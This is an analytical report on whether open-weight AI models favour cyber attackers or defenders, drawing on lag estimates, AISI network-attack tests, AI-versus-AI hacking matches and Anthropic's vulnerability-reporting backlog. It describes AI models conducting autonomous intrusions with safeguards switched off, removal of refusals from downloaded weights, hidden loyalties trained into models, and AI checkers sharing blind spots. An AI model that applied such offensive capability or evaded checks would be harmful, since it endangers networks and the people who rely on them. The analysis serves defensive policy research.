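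Other groups have made their own estimates, and *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists several. CAISI has assessed both GLM models, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives a figure from CAISI's parent agency for the newer one. Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

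| Source, 2026 | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Leading open models | General | 4 on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| AsiaOne, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated networks | About 5 |
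| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 |

Three to seven months is a fairly narrow range for such different methods, but the details don't agree. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in hacking, where it matched a model from February. Epoch's two figures show the opposite. The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, analyzed 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

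How close GLM-5.3 comes to other models depends on the test. According to AsiaOne, it built working attacks in 12 percent of attempts in Anthropic's tests, close to Mythos's 14 percent. But it completed only three of the 13 multi-stage attacks that the security firm Irregular gave it. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

### What a lag protects and what it weakens

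During the lag, people with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before anyone can download an equivalent. AISI calls this preparation time. A lag of four to seven months is about 17 to 30 weeks, and Landolt and colleagues' model found that a 24-week window worked best for Mythos Preview. Defenders may therefore get roughly the window they need without anyone enforcing it, provided the developer lets them use the closed model during that time.

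Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 arrived with comparable skills, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). But defenders still have to fix the flaws they find. If they finish at a constant rate, as Commey assumes, an organization that takes two years on average to put protection in place has about a one in five chance of finishing within five and a half months, compared with about two in three for one that takes five months on average.

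A leader that wants to dominate has the same few months in which no downloader has anything comparable. How much it could do in that time depends on what its model can do that others can't, and a lag in months is a poor measure of that. In July the best American models could take over the target in about half of the V8 tasks, while Kimi K3 couldn't in any of them. If domination depended on that ability, a rival with Kimi K3 would have been no check on the leader, however soon Kimi K3's successor was due.

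Published lags also tend to understate how far behind the followers are. Raschka compares models the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. If a developer published a new model every four months, each 64 days behind on release, its users would be between two and six months behind, and about four on average.

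The developer of an open model may be closer to the frontier than the people who download it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release. Moonshot could keep a more dangerous version for itself. Keeping that version private would be sensible for safety, but it would also make Moonshot a stronger counterweight to Anthropic or OpenAI than any number of its users.

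Kokotajlo said he would feel better with several companies within three months of the frontier. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot was within that range on the day it published and just outside it by early December. Open models that catch up faster are better checks on the leader, but they leave defenders less time to prepare. Three developers at about the same level that keep their weights private can check one another without letting criminals download equally capable models any sooner.

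### One attack against a leader's whole output

The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the number of weights as 2.8 trillion, so each takes up half a byte. AI chips commonly have 80 gigabytes of memory, so a holder needs at least 18 of them just to load the model. Chips usually come in servers of eight, so the holder needs three servers, not counting any memory for the text the model is processing or for more than a few users. A hospital group could afford this, but most volunteer programmers couldn't.

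People with less hardware can only run models that match earlier frontier models. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the abilities of frontier models within a year. Others rent an open model from a hosting company. They aren't really holders, because they depend on the host, but they can move to another host that runs the same weights.

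Renting a model makes a single attack cheap. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt to attack a simulated network. At advertised prices, that many tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI rented the open models from other hosts, so its real costs may have differed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human help.

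Many cheap attempts can make up for a weaker model. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten tries. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with the best closed model. In a real network, failed attempts might set off alarms. Repetition also doesn't help when a model fails at the same step every time, as Kimi K3 may have done on the V8 tasks. Still, an attacker needs to get in only once, so being a few months behind and short of money is only a modest handicap.

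Restraining a frontier company or a large state takes much more than one success. The leader can run huge numbers of copies at once to do research, write software, plan operations and train the next model. Suppose it has a million chips, and a thousand hospitals each have 24. Even if the hospitals pooled their machines perfectly, they would have 2.4 percent of the leader's computing power, and matching it would take almost 42,000 hospitals. The hospitals would also have patients to care for and would be using an older model.

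Computing power is very unevenly spread between countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. These figures show where the chips are, but some of their users are in other countries. Several competing companies share the American 72 percent, so that figure exaggerates the imbalance between companies. The imbalance between governments is real, because the US government has legal power over all of those companies.

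Small holders can't catch up by waiting, either. Epoch finds that the new computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If total capacity grows at the same pace, the share of a holder that buys three servers and then stops will halve about every nine months.

Most downloaders therefore add to the second term of D/n + pn, the risk of misuse, and do almost nothing to reduce the first, the risk of domination. One exception is that they can test a model for hidden loyalties, which takes only three servers. But they can test only published weights, and a leader planning to dominate has little reason to publish the model it intends to use.

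### A thousand copies and three opinions

Suppose three AI checkers examine a plan or a program for dangers, and each misses 10 percent of them. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same danger 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose half of each checker's misses come from a flaw all three share. Then all three miss 5 percent of dangers because of that flaw. Their other misses are independent and rarely coincide, so the total stays at about 5 percent, fifty times the rate without the shared flaw.

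Adding 997 more checkers with the same flaw leaves the share of dangers that every checker misses at 5 percent, while adding just one that also misses 10 percent of dangers, but for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 0.5 percent. A thousand hospitals that download the same model are like the checkers with the same flaw. They may give the model different instructions or retrain it a little, and its answers vary somewhat from one run to the next, but every copy contains whatever the model learned wrongly in training.

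The three checkers might instead be models from three companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models in the smaller collection were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. In the larger collection, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

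Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when their companies and designs differed. Goel and colleagues, using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, the holders strong enough to check a leader will also be the ones most likely to share its errors.

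Kim and colleagues then had one model grade the others. It gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In another experiment, up to 20 imaginary employers each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model ranked highest. With 20 employers, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews if the rankings were unrelated. When each employer used a model chosen at random, about 20 percent got none.

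Both results partly reflect things other than shared error. Some applicants are weaker, and sensible employers would agree about them. If the official answer to a test question is mistaken, accurate models will all give the same answer and be marked wrong, which may explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from finding a hidden weakness in a power company's network.

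*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a successor study, examined forecasting, where apparent shared errors can't simply come from a mistaken answer key. It compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 questions. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 would mean that their errors rise and fall together perfectly. The average correlation was 0.77, and slightly higher without the questions whose answers might have been in the training data. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

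A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent opinions. If n forecasters make errors of similar size and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand to 1.3. With r at 0.2, as among people, three forecasters are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, and a thousand to 5. This probably overstates the difference between models and people, because the human range comes from other research and surprising events make all forecasters wrong at once. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Even so, having three companies clearly doesn't guarantee three independent opinions.

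Companies that train on the same internet text and hire from the same universities will produce similar models. Distillation may make them more similar. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, didn't respond to Axios. If the claim is true, the Chinese model learned partly from the two American models' answers, perhaps including their mistakes, and is a less independent check on them than it appears.

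Similarity between models can help a defender patch software before attackers exploit it, but checking a model's behavior requires a checker that makes different mistakes. If the purpose of having many holders is to provide such checks, how differently their models were made matters more than how many people downloaded them. The checkers should also include some humans, who may be slower but whose errors seem to overlap less.

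### Theft, outages, withdrawal and capture

The July 2026 letter's warning about single points of failure covers several kinds of failure, and extra holders don't cure them all.

Extra holders make theft more likely if each is trying to keep the weights secret. If each holder has a 2 percent chance per year of having its weights stolen, the yearly chance that at least one theft succeeds is 5.9 percent with three holders and 18 percent with ten. Publishing the weights removes the need to steal them because would-be thieves get a copy, but the people they might attack then have the model too. A local copy also protects customers' data from break-ins at the AI company. A hospital can keep its records in its own building, for example, but it then has to guard its own servers, which it may do worse than the company.

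Outages are the easiest failure to fix. A firm that runs its own copy of a model can keep working when its usual provider goes down, and a model five months old is good enough for most office work. A second provider can also serve as a backup. If each provider is down 1 percent of the time and their outages are independent, both are down 0.01 percent of the time. If half of each provider's outages come from a cloud company they both use, both are down about 0.5 percent of the time. An open model on that same cloud would go down with them. The thousands of other holders don't make the firm's backup any more reliable, though the firm could get its own copy only because the model was published.

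Open weights also let users keep running the version they have if a provider withdraws service, even in the middle of an emergency. But if the developer stops publishing new versions, that model falls further behind each month. This matters little for sorting invoices but a great deal for defending a network against attackers with newer models. A second provider would supply a current model, but it could also withdraw its service.

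Political capture is a harder case, because a government can take control at different points. If it forces a provider to cut off the government's critics, those who already have a copy of the weights can carry on, especially abroad. But the government still has the provider's best model and can decide what the provider builds next. It can also order people under its authority to stop using a model, as President Trump did when he told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Running the weights on their own servers wouldn't have exempted the agencies.

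Capture before release is worse. If a government or an insider gets a developer to train a hidden bias or loyalty into a model, publishing the weights delivers it to every downloader. Outsiders are more likely to find it in weights they can examine. But a closed provider that finds it can replace the model for all its customers at once, while each downloader has to hear about the problem and act on it. More copies of the same model therefore spread this failure further, though a model from another developer, with its own training data and under a different government, does limit it.

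Commey's scans showed that one-time losses of this kind affect the choice of policy, but they can't show how large the losses are. A local copy is a good remedy for outages and withdrawal at any plausible size of loss. To protect against capture, users need a choice of developers that aren't all controlled by the same government. They have very little choice at the frontier, because the leading closed models are all American and the best open ones come from companies under the Chinese government.

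## Attack and defense with the same model: controlled cyber tests

The July 2026 letter's main security claim is that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. A fair test of how much such models protect defenders would pit live opponents against each other and give both sides the same model, time and money. It would also require defenders to keep their services running, since they could otherwise block attacks by switching their computers off.

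Even that test would show only who tends to win when both sides have the model. The decision to release a model depends on how the results change when both sides get it. Suppose attackers break into 10 percent of machines when neither side has AI, and 28 percent when both do. Defenders would still win most of the time, but the model would have nearly tripled the break-ins. Ideally, researchers would run the same contest with a weaker model on both sides, then a stronger one, and see whether break-ins rise or fall. Landolt and colleagues simulated such an upgrade, but with estimated rather than measured success rates.

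### Fifteen minutes on a vulnerable machine

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, came reasonably close to the fair test. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for security specialists. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team ran one AI agent to attack the other team's machine and another to defend its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

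With two teams per match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense.

| Outcome | Number out of 46 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 13 | 28.3% | 17–43% |
| Defender found a flaw | 28 | 60.9% | 47–74% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40–68% |
| Defender patched a flaw and services stayed up | 11 | 23.9% | 14–38% |
| Defender patched a flaw, services stayed up and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% | 8–28% |

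Defenders patched flaws significantly more often than attackers gained access (p = 0.019). But a patched machine may still have other flaws, and a patch can take down the website. When Balassone and colleagues also required the services to stay up, the defenders' success rate fell to slightly below the attackers' 28.3 percent. It fell further when they also required that no attacker got in. Neither of these stricter rates differs significantly from the attackers' rate.

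The sample is too small to establish what they call near-parity. For defense that keeps services running, the confidence interval for the difference extends from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. The 46 results also come from only 23 matches, and two teams that fail on the same difficult machine provide less information than two that fail on different machines.

The defending agents often damaged their own systems by changing settings that had nothing to do with a flaw, such as those for remote login, and they lost points when services stopped working. Twelve matches were draws. In eight of the 11 that had a winner, neither team captured any of the files that counted as proof of a successful attack, and the team whose services had stayed up longer won.

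In the match-by-match results, attackers never got into 33 of the 46 machines, and 18 of those 33 also kept full service. The strictest measure counts only seven of the 18 as successes, because the defender hadn't patched anything on the other 11. An owner would be happy with any of the 18 results, though some may have been due to luck.

Attackers got into 8 of the 25 patched machines and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones, so the matches provide no evidence that the patches kept anyone out. However, the sample is far too small to show that patching is useless. Some attackers may have got in before the patch, and a machine whose flaws are easy for a defender to find is probably easy to attack as well.

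### How fair the matches were

The defending agents started with full administrator access to their machines, while the attacking agents got only a network address. Real system administrators also have full access, so this setup is less one-sided than it sounds. But they usually need permission to change a working system, while the defending agents could change anything immediately.

The fifteen-minute limit affected both sides. It was often too short for an attack with several stages, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. A real attacker can come back the next day. The defenders also had to start at the same moment as their attackers, whereas real defenders can spend weeks preparing before an attack.

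The two sets of teams had equal time budgets, but one had recorded model costs of $112 and the other $82. Each figure combines attack and defense, so it doesn't show which costs more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes how capable it appears, so a contest with larger budgets might end differently.

People also redirected agents that got stuck, so the agents weren't fully autonomous. The two lead researchers work at Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt it. That commercial interest is a reason for caution about the paper's more sweeping claims, such as its suggestion that language models are naturally better at recognizing attacks than at inventing them. It is less reason to doubt the main result, since the company's defending agents did rather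 poorly on the stricter measures.

The model's age matters more, because Claude Sonnet 4 is from well before the jump in hacking ability in the spring of 2026. Newer models might break fewer services when they patch, but they might also finish the long attacks that Sonnet 4 couldn't. Balassone and colleagues tested only one model, so we can't tell from their results which improvement would be larger. They also couldn't simply repeat the matches, because Hack The Box closed that part of its platform in June 2025.

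### Finding and patching with nobody attacking

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested only defense. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help, including flaws the organizers had planted in widely used open-source software. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and produced patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes.

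In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, equal improvement starts to help defenders once each side finds half of the flaws. The finalists found more than half of the planted flaws, which is a good sign for the pluralist case. But it took seven systems together to find that many, and nobody knows what share of the real flaws they found. The competition also had no attacker searching the same code, and it ended once the patches were written, so no hospital had to install them.

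Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the competition's finalists credits to use their closed models, so much of this defensive work was done through controlled access. The competition therefore doesn't show that defenders need the weights.

### Attacks on networks that nobody guards

AISI's 2026 tests used much stronger models and more realistic networks, but they covered only attack. The model starts with a foothold inside a simulated company network and tries to take it over.

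| Reported in 2026 | Network | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
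| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

No model had completed either of the first two networks before these tests. In AISI's April report, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI called both networks small and undefended, and their designers had built in a route for the attacker to find.

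Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to last a lot longer.

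GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per successful attack. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its networks before. But a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended, so the perfect scores may overstate their performance against the network as designed. The 11 attacks by GPT-6 Astra also exclude runs that didn't finish.

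Other tests suggest the jump is real but the models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy ones, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult, "Elite" challenges.

No active defenders took part in any of AISI's network tests in the table. In July, AISI said its networks also lacked defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alert. The results show that the best models became much better at breaking into networks within eight months, which is alarming, but they don't show whether a defender with the same model would have stopped the attack.

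AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary OpenAI customers would not get the same results. Someone who holds the weights might get them, because they can remove the refusals. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra may be available to download between March and June 2027.

### The same test as a security inspection

Zero Energy offers some support for the case for open weights. Its designers had followed good security practice and the NCSC had checked their work, yet the models found unintended ways in. A company that ran such a model on its own network before an attacker did could find these routes for about $168 per run. AISI's engineers have already used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform.

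Whether inspection gives defenders an advantage depends partly on how many routes there are. If every run finds the same one, closing it may stop an attacker with the same model. If a network has 20 equally easy routes and each run finds one at random, 12 runs will find about nine of them and leave about 11 open. The attacker then has a 54 percent chance of finding an open route on its first try. After 50 runs, which would cost about $8,400 at the median price, fewer than two routes would remain on average. The defender also has to close the routes without breaking anything, which the agents in the Hack The Box matches did badly.

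AISI could directly test the claim that equal access protects defenders. It could give GPT-6.2 Astra a week to inspect and repair Zero Energy, require the network's services to keep working, and then have a fresh copy of the model attack the network. If the attacks still succeeded every time, that would be strong evidence against the claim. If most of them failed, that would support it, at least for organizations that can make repairs that quickly.

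### What live defenders change

A security team can also stop an attack that is already under way. In 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency tested two organizations with live defenders, although the attackers were people rather than AI agents. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the agency's team got into both. The water facility quickly noticed the intruders, isolated them and stopped them from going further. The government organization received security alerts but did not act on them.

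Two organizations are too few to establish which outcome is typical, but the difference between them shows how much a test on an undefended network leaves out. A model that can take over Zero Energy might have failed at the water facility, or it might have worked quietly enough to avoid notice.

Speed matters as well as skill. Suppose defenders have a 5 percent chance each hour of noticing an attack and stopping it. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would succeed 11 percent of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours, it would succeed 45 percent of the time, and at 5.3 hours, 76 percent. If AI monitoring raised the defenders' chance to 20 percent an hour, the 15.4-hour attack would succeed only 3 percent of the time. Both models completed the network in AISI's test, so their success rates don't show this difference in speed, which could matter a great deal to a company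 with active defenders.

### Why attackers might gain more anyway

Many security specialists expect AI to help attackers more than defenders, regardless of the results of 15-minute matches. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), Yujin Potter and colleagues compared benchmark results, reviewed the literature and polled experts. They found that attackers already used AI widely, while defenders used it much less, especially for fixing flaws and deploying the fixes. The experts expected attackers to keep their advantage, though by a shrinking margin. The poll is useful evidence of informed opinion, but it predates the models of 2026.

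Balassone and colleagues summarize four common arguments for an attacker advantage. The existing tests can examine some of them much better than others.

A defender has to block every method of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. By the strictest measure in the Hack The Box matches, which tests this on a single machine, defenders succeeded in seven of 46 cases. A company may have thousands of machines, and one weak machine can be enough to let an attacker in.

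Attackers can also try again after they fail. AISI's repeated runs show how often a model succeeds, but the test networks have no alarms, so a failed attempt wastes only time and money. The tests therefore let attackers benefit fully from persistence without risking detection.

Defenders have to keep everything working, and the matches tested this constraint best. The defenders' success rate fell by more than half when services had to stay up. But this may be a temporary weakness of the AI agents, because a model that understood the whole system better would break less of it.

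The remaining argument is that repairs are expensive and slow to reach the machines that need them, especially in places like hospitals. None of these tests measured that delay. An agent in a match could patch a machine as soon as it found a flaw, while a hospital may have to wait until nobody needs the machine.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks organisational obstacles are the main reason AI will help attackers more than defenders, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Chismon cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacking agent can try something and see at once whether it worked. An AI model can write a patch for defenders, but it can't approve the budget they need. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, lists the NCSC's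 examples of what holds defenders back: getting money to replace an old server, finding a time to install patches, and getting approval for a change when nobody is sure what it might break.

This argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that the obstacles are permanent. A manager who sees an agent break into the company's own network for $168 may approve the new server sooner. A model that tests a patch thoroughly could also make people less afraid to install it. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* itself says that defenders can do much to make use of AI agents.

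Balassone and colleagues propose adding such delays to future contests, for example by making each patch pass through several stages before it takes effect. Researchers could lengthen the delay until attackers won most matches. This would show how quickly an organization has to patch its systems for equal access to protect it.

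## Finding, patching and responding: the cyber record outside the laboratory

A software flaw remains open to attack until someone finds it, confirms that it is real, fixes it and releases the fix, and each organization that uses the software installs that fix. More holders of a capable model can speed up some of these steps but do little for others. Figures for most of these steps have been available since April 2026.

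Much of the cyber record outside the laboratory comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

### From a suspicion to a patch

Finding possible software flaws is now cheap. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, start from a campaign in which Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs and got several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833. But these findings are only suspected flaws. Someone still has to check each one, show that an attacker could use it and prepare a patch, which the software's maintainers then have to review and release.

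Checking reports of flaws can quickly become more expensive than finding the flaws, as the Firefox work suggests. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 went through nearly 6,000 files of the browser's code, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert needs half an hour to two hours per report and costs $100 to $250 an hour, so checking costs $255 to $2,545 per accepted flaw. They guess that the model's share is $227 to $909. At the midpoints of these ranges, finding a flaw costs about $570 and checking costs about $1,400, so even a free model would reduce the total, which excludes repairs, by less than a third.

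A second outsider who scans the same program therefore mostly adds to the backlog of reports. Access helps much more when the person using the model also owns the code. Mozilla connected Mythos Preview to an existing system that removes duplicates, tracks bugs and tests patches, and fixed 271 flaws the model had found in Firefox 150. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool built on a publicly available Claude model, businesses using it patched more than 2,100 flaws without needing the model's weights. Anthropic says they were faster than open-source projects largely because they were repairing their own code.

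Open-source projects depend on maintainers, many of them volunteers, who have a long backlog. The table combines the May figures with those Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard in November. The May counts of reports and patches come from Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

| Flaws found by Anthropic's models in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
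| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them and less than 2 percent of all candidates. Between the two dates, the models produced about 91 new candidates a day, and maintainers released about three patches a day. At that pace, clearing the 4,458 open reports would take nearly four years. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports will turn out to be false and maintainers don't always announce a fix.

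Much of the delay comes before maintainers receive a report. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 reports after this review. Someone else had already reported some of the rest, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others. It sent maintainers a further 3,225 without an outside check. Some maintainers had already asked it in May to slow down.

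Maintainers also tend to rate the model's findings as less serious than the model does. The project behind curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It had accepted six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess nine. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) uses Anthropic's own records to compare ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Patrick Garrity, who wrote both pieces, works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability intelligence and has a reason to judge a newcomer harshly. He counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's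 public ledger, against 629 on its dashboard, and both numbers are small compared with the number of candidates.

If every maintainer had a copy of a good model, they could use it to find flaws and to draft and check repairs. Pesoli and colleagues favor this, and they think it unsafe for defenders to depend on a few frontier companies for price, access and independence. But AI-written patches can introduce new security problems, according to research by 1Password and Veracode cited in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Someone who knows the code therefore has to review them. Many maintainers do this unpaid, at night and on weekends. A free model saves them money but only partly makes up for their lack of time.

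### Getting the patch installed

A patch protects users only once they install it, and many are slow to do so. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication. They call organizations that lag in these ways "trailing-edge," meaning that they run old software, employ few security staff and spend money on security mostly after an attack.

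There have always been more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them, so a small firm could reasonably expect to be left alone. AI changes that by making attacks cheaper. A gang that expects to get $1,000 out of a dental practice won't spend $5,000 worth of an expert's time on it, but it might spend $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest network.

The dental practice gains little from the right to download a model, because it doesn't install the patches it already gets for free. It could benefit if its software supplier used a model to find flaws earlier and installed the patches automatically. Murphy and Stone expect many organizations that lag in security to improve only after attackers have done them serious damage.

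Pesoli and colleagues cite a VulnCheck report on 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation came in 2025. In 29 percent of these cases, attackers were exploiting the flaw on or before the day it appeared in the CVE list, the standard public catalog of software vulnerabilities. An organization that waited for the listing was too late in those cases but had at least some time to act in the other 71 percent.

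By the end of 2025, only about 1 percent of the flaws cataloged that year were confirmed to have been exploited. Patching would be far easier if defenders knew which 1 percent to fix first, but having more people look for flaws makes the list longer without identifying the ones that matter.

Attackers have ways in other than software flaws. In Verizon's 2025 report on breaches, 20 percent began with a software flaw, 22 percent with stolen or misused credentials and 16 percent with phishing. The security company Mandiant, which investigates a different set of incidents, put software flaws at 33 percent. So even perfect patching would leave open the routes attackers used in roughly two thirds to four fifths of these cases. These figures predate the models of 2026, which may already have shortened the time defenders have.

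### Whether defenders and attackers find the same flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that repairs protect more when attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, an overlap security researchers call rediscovery. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker knows ten of them. If defenders repair 100 at random, the attacker still has nine on average. With enough overlap, 100 repairs might include eight of the ten.

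Two studies from 2017 estimated how often outsiders independently discover software flaws that someone else has already found. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined about 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders discover around 5.7 percent of such a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of flaws in browsers and other common software, and put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 percent. An attacker's stockpile would take about 12 years to shrink by half at RAND's rate, and about three years at 20 percent. The rates differ probably because people who keep exploits secret choose ones that others are unlikely to find, while public bug hunters concentrate on the same popular programs.

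Both estimates are about people, and AI might raise the rate a great deal if everyone starts scanning the same code with similar models. There are some signs of this. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Between September 8 and November 2, the findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670, about 23 percent of the findings made public by then. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in the queue.

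That is plausible, but 23 percent isn't a rediscovery rate. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so the jump may partly reflect the timing of those updates. The label also doesn't show how long rediscovery took. Most importantly, these are mostly cases of two defenders finding the same vulnerability, while depletion depends on whether defenders and attackers find the same ones.

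The record of exploitation doesn't settle the question either. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the CVE list to Anthropic and knows of attackers exploiting two of them. Usually about 1 percent of entries are exploited, which would mean four or five here, but two is well within the range of chance. Even a clear shortfall would be ambiguous, because it could mean that the flaws were patched in time or that no attacker wanted to use them.

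Researchers could run a direct experiment fairly easily by having two companies' models search the same program separately. If the first found 100 flaws and the second 80, with 40 in common, a defender who fixed everything the second found would remove 40 percent of the flaws available to an attacker using the first. Researchers could then repeat the search with two copies of the same model, where the overlap should be larger. If it were much larger, publishing a model would at least let defenders find most of the flaws that others who downloaded it would find. Publishing the model would help less against an intelligence service with a private model or a stockpile of exploits that people found by hand.

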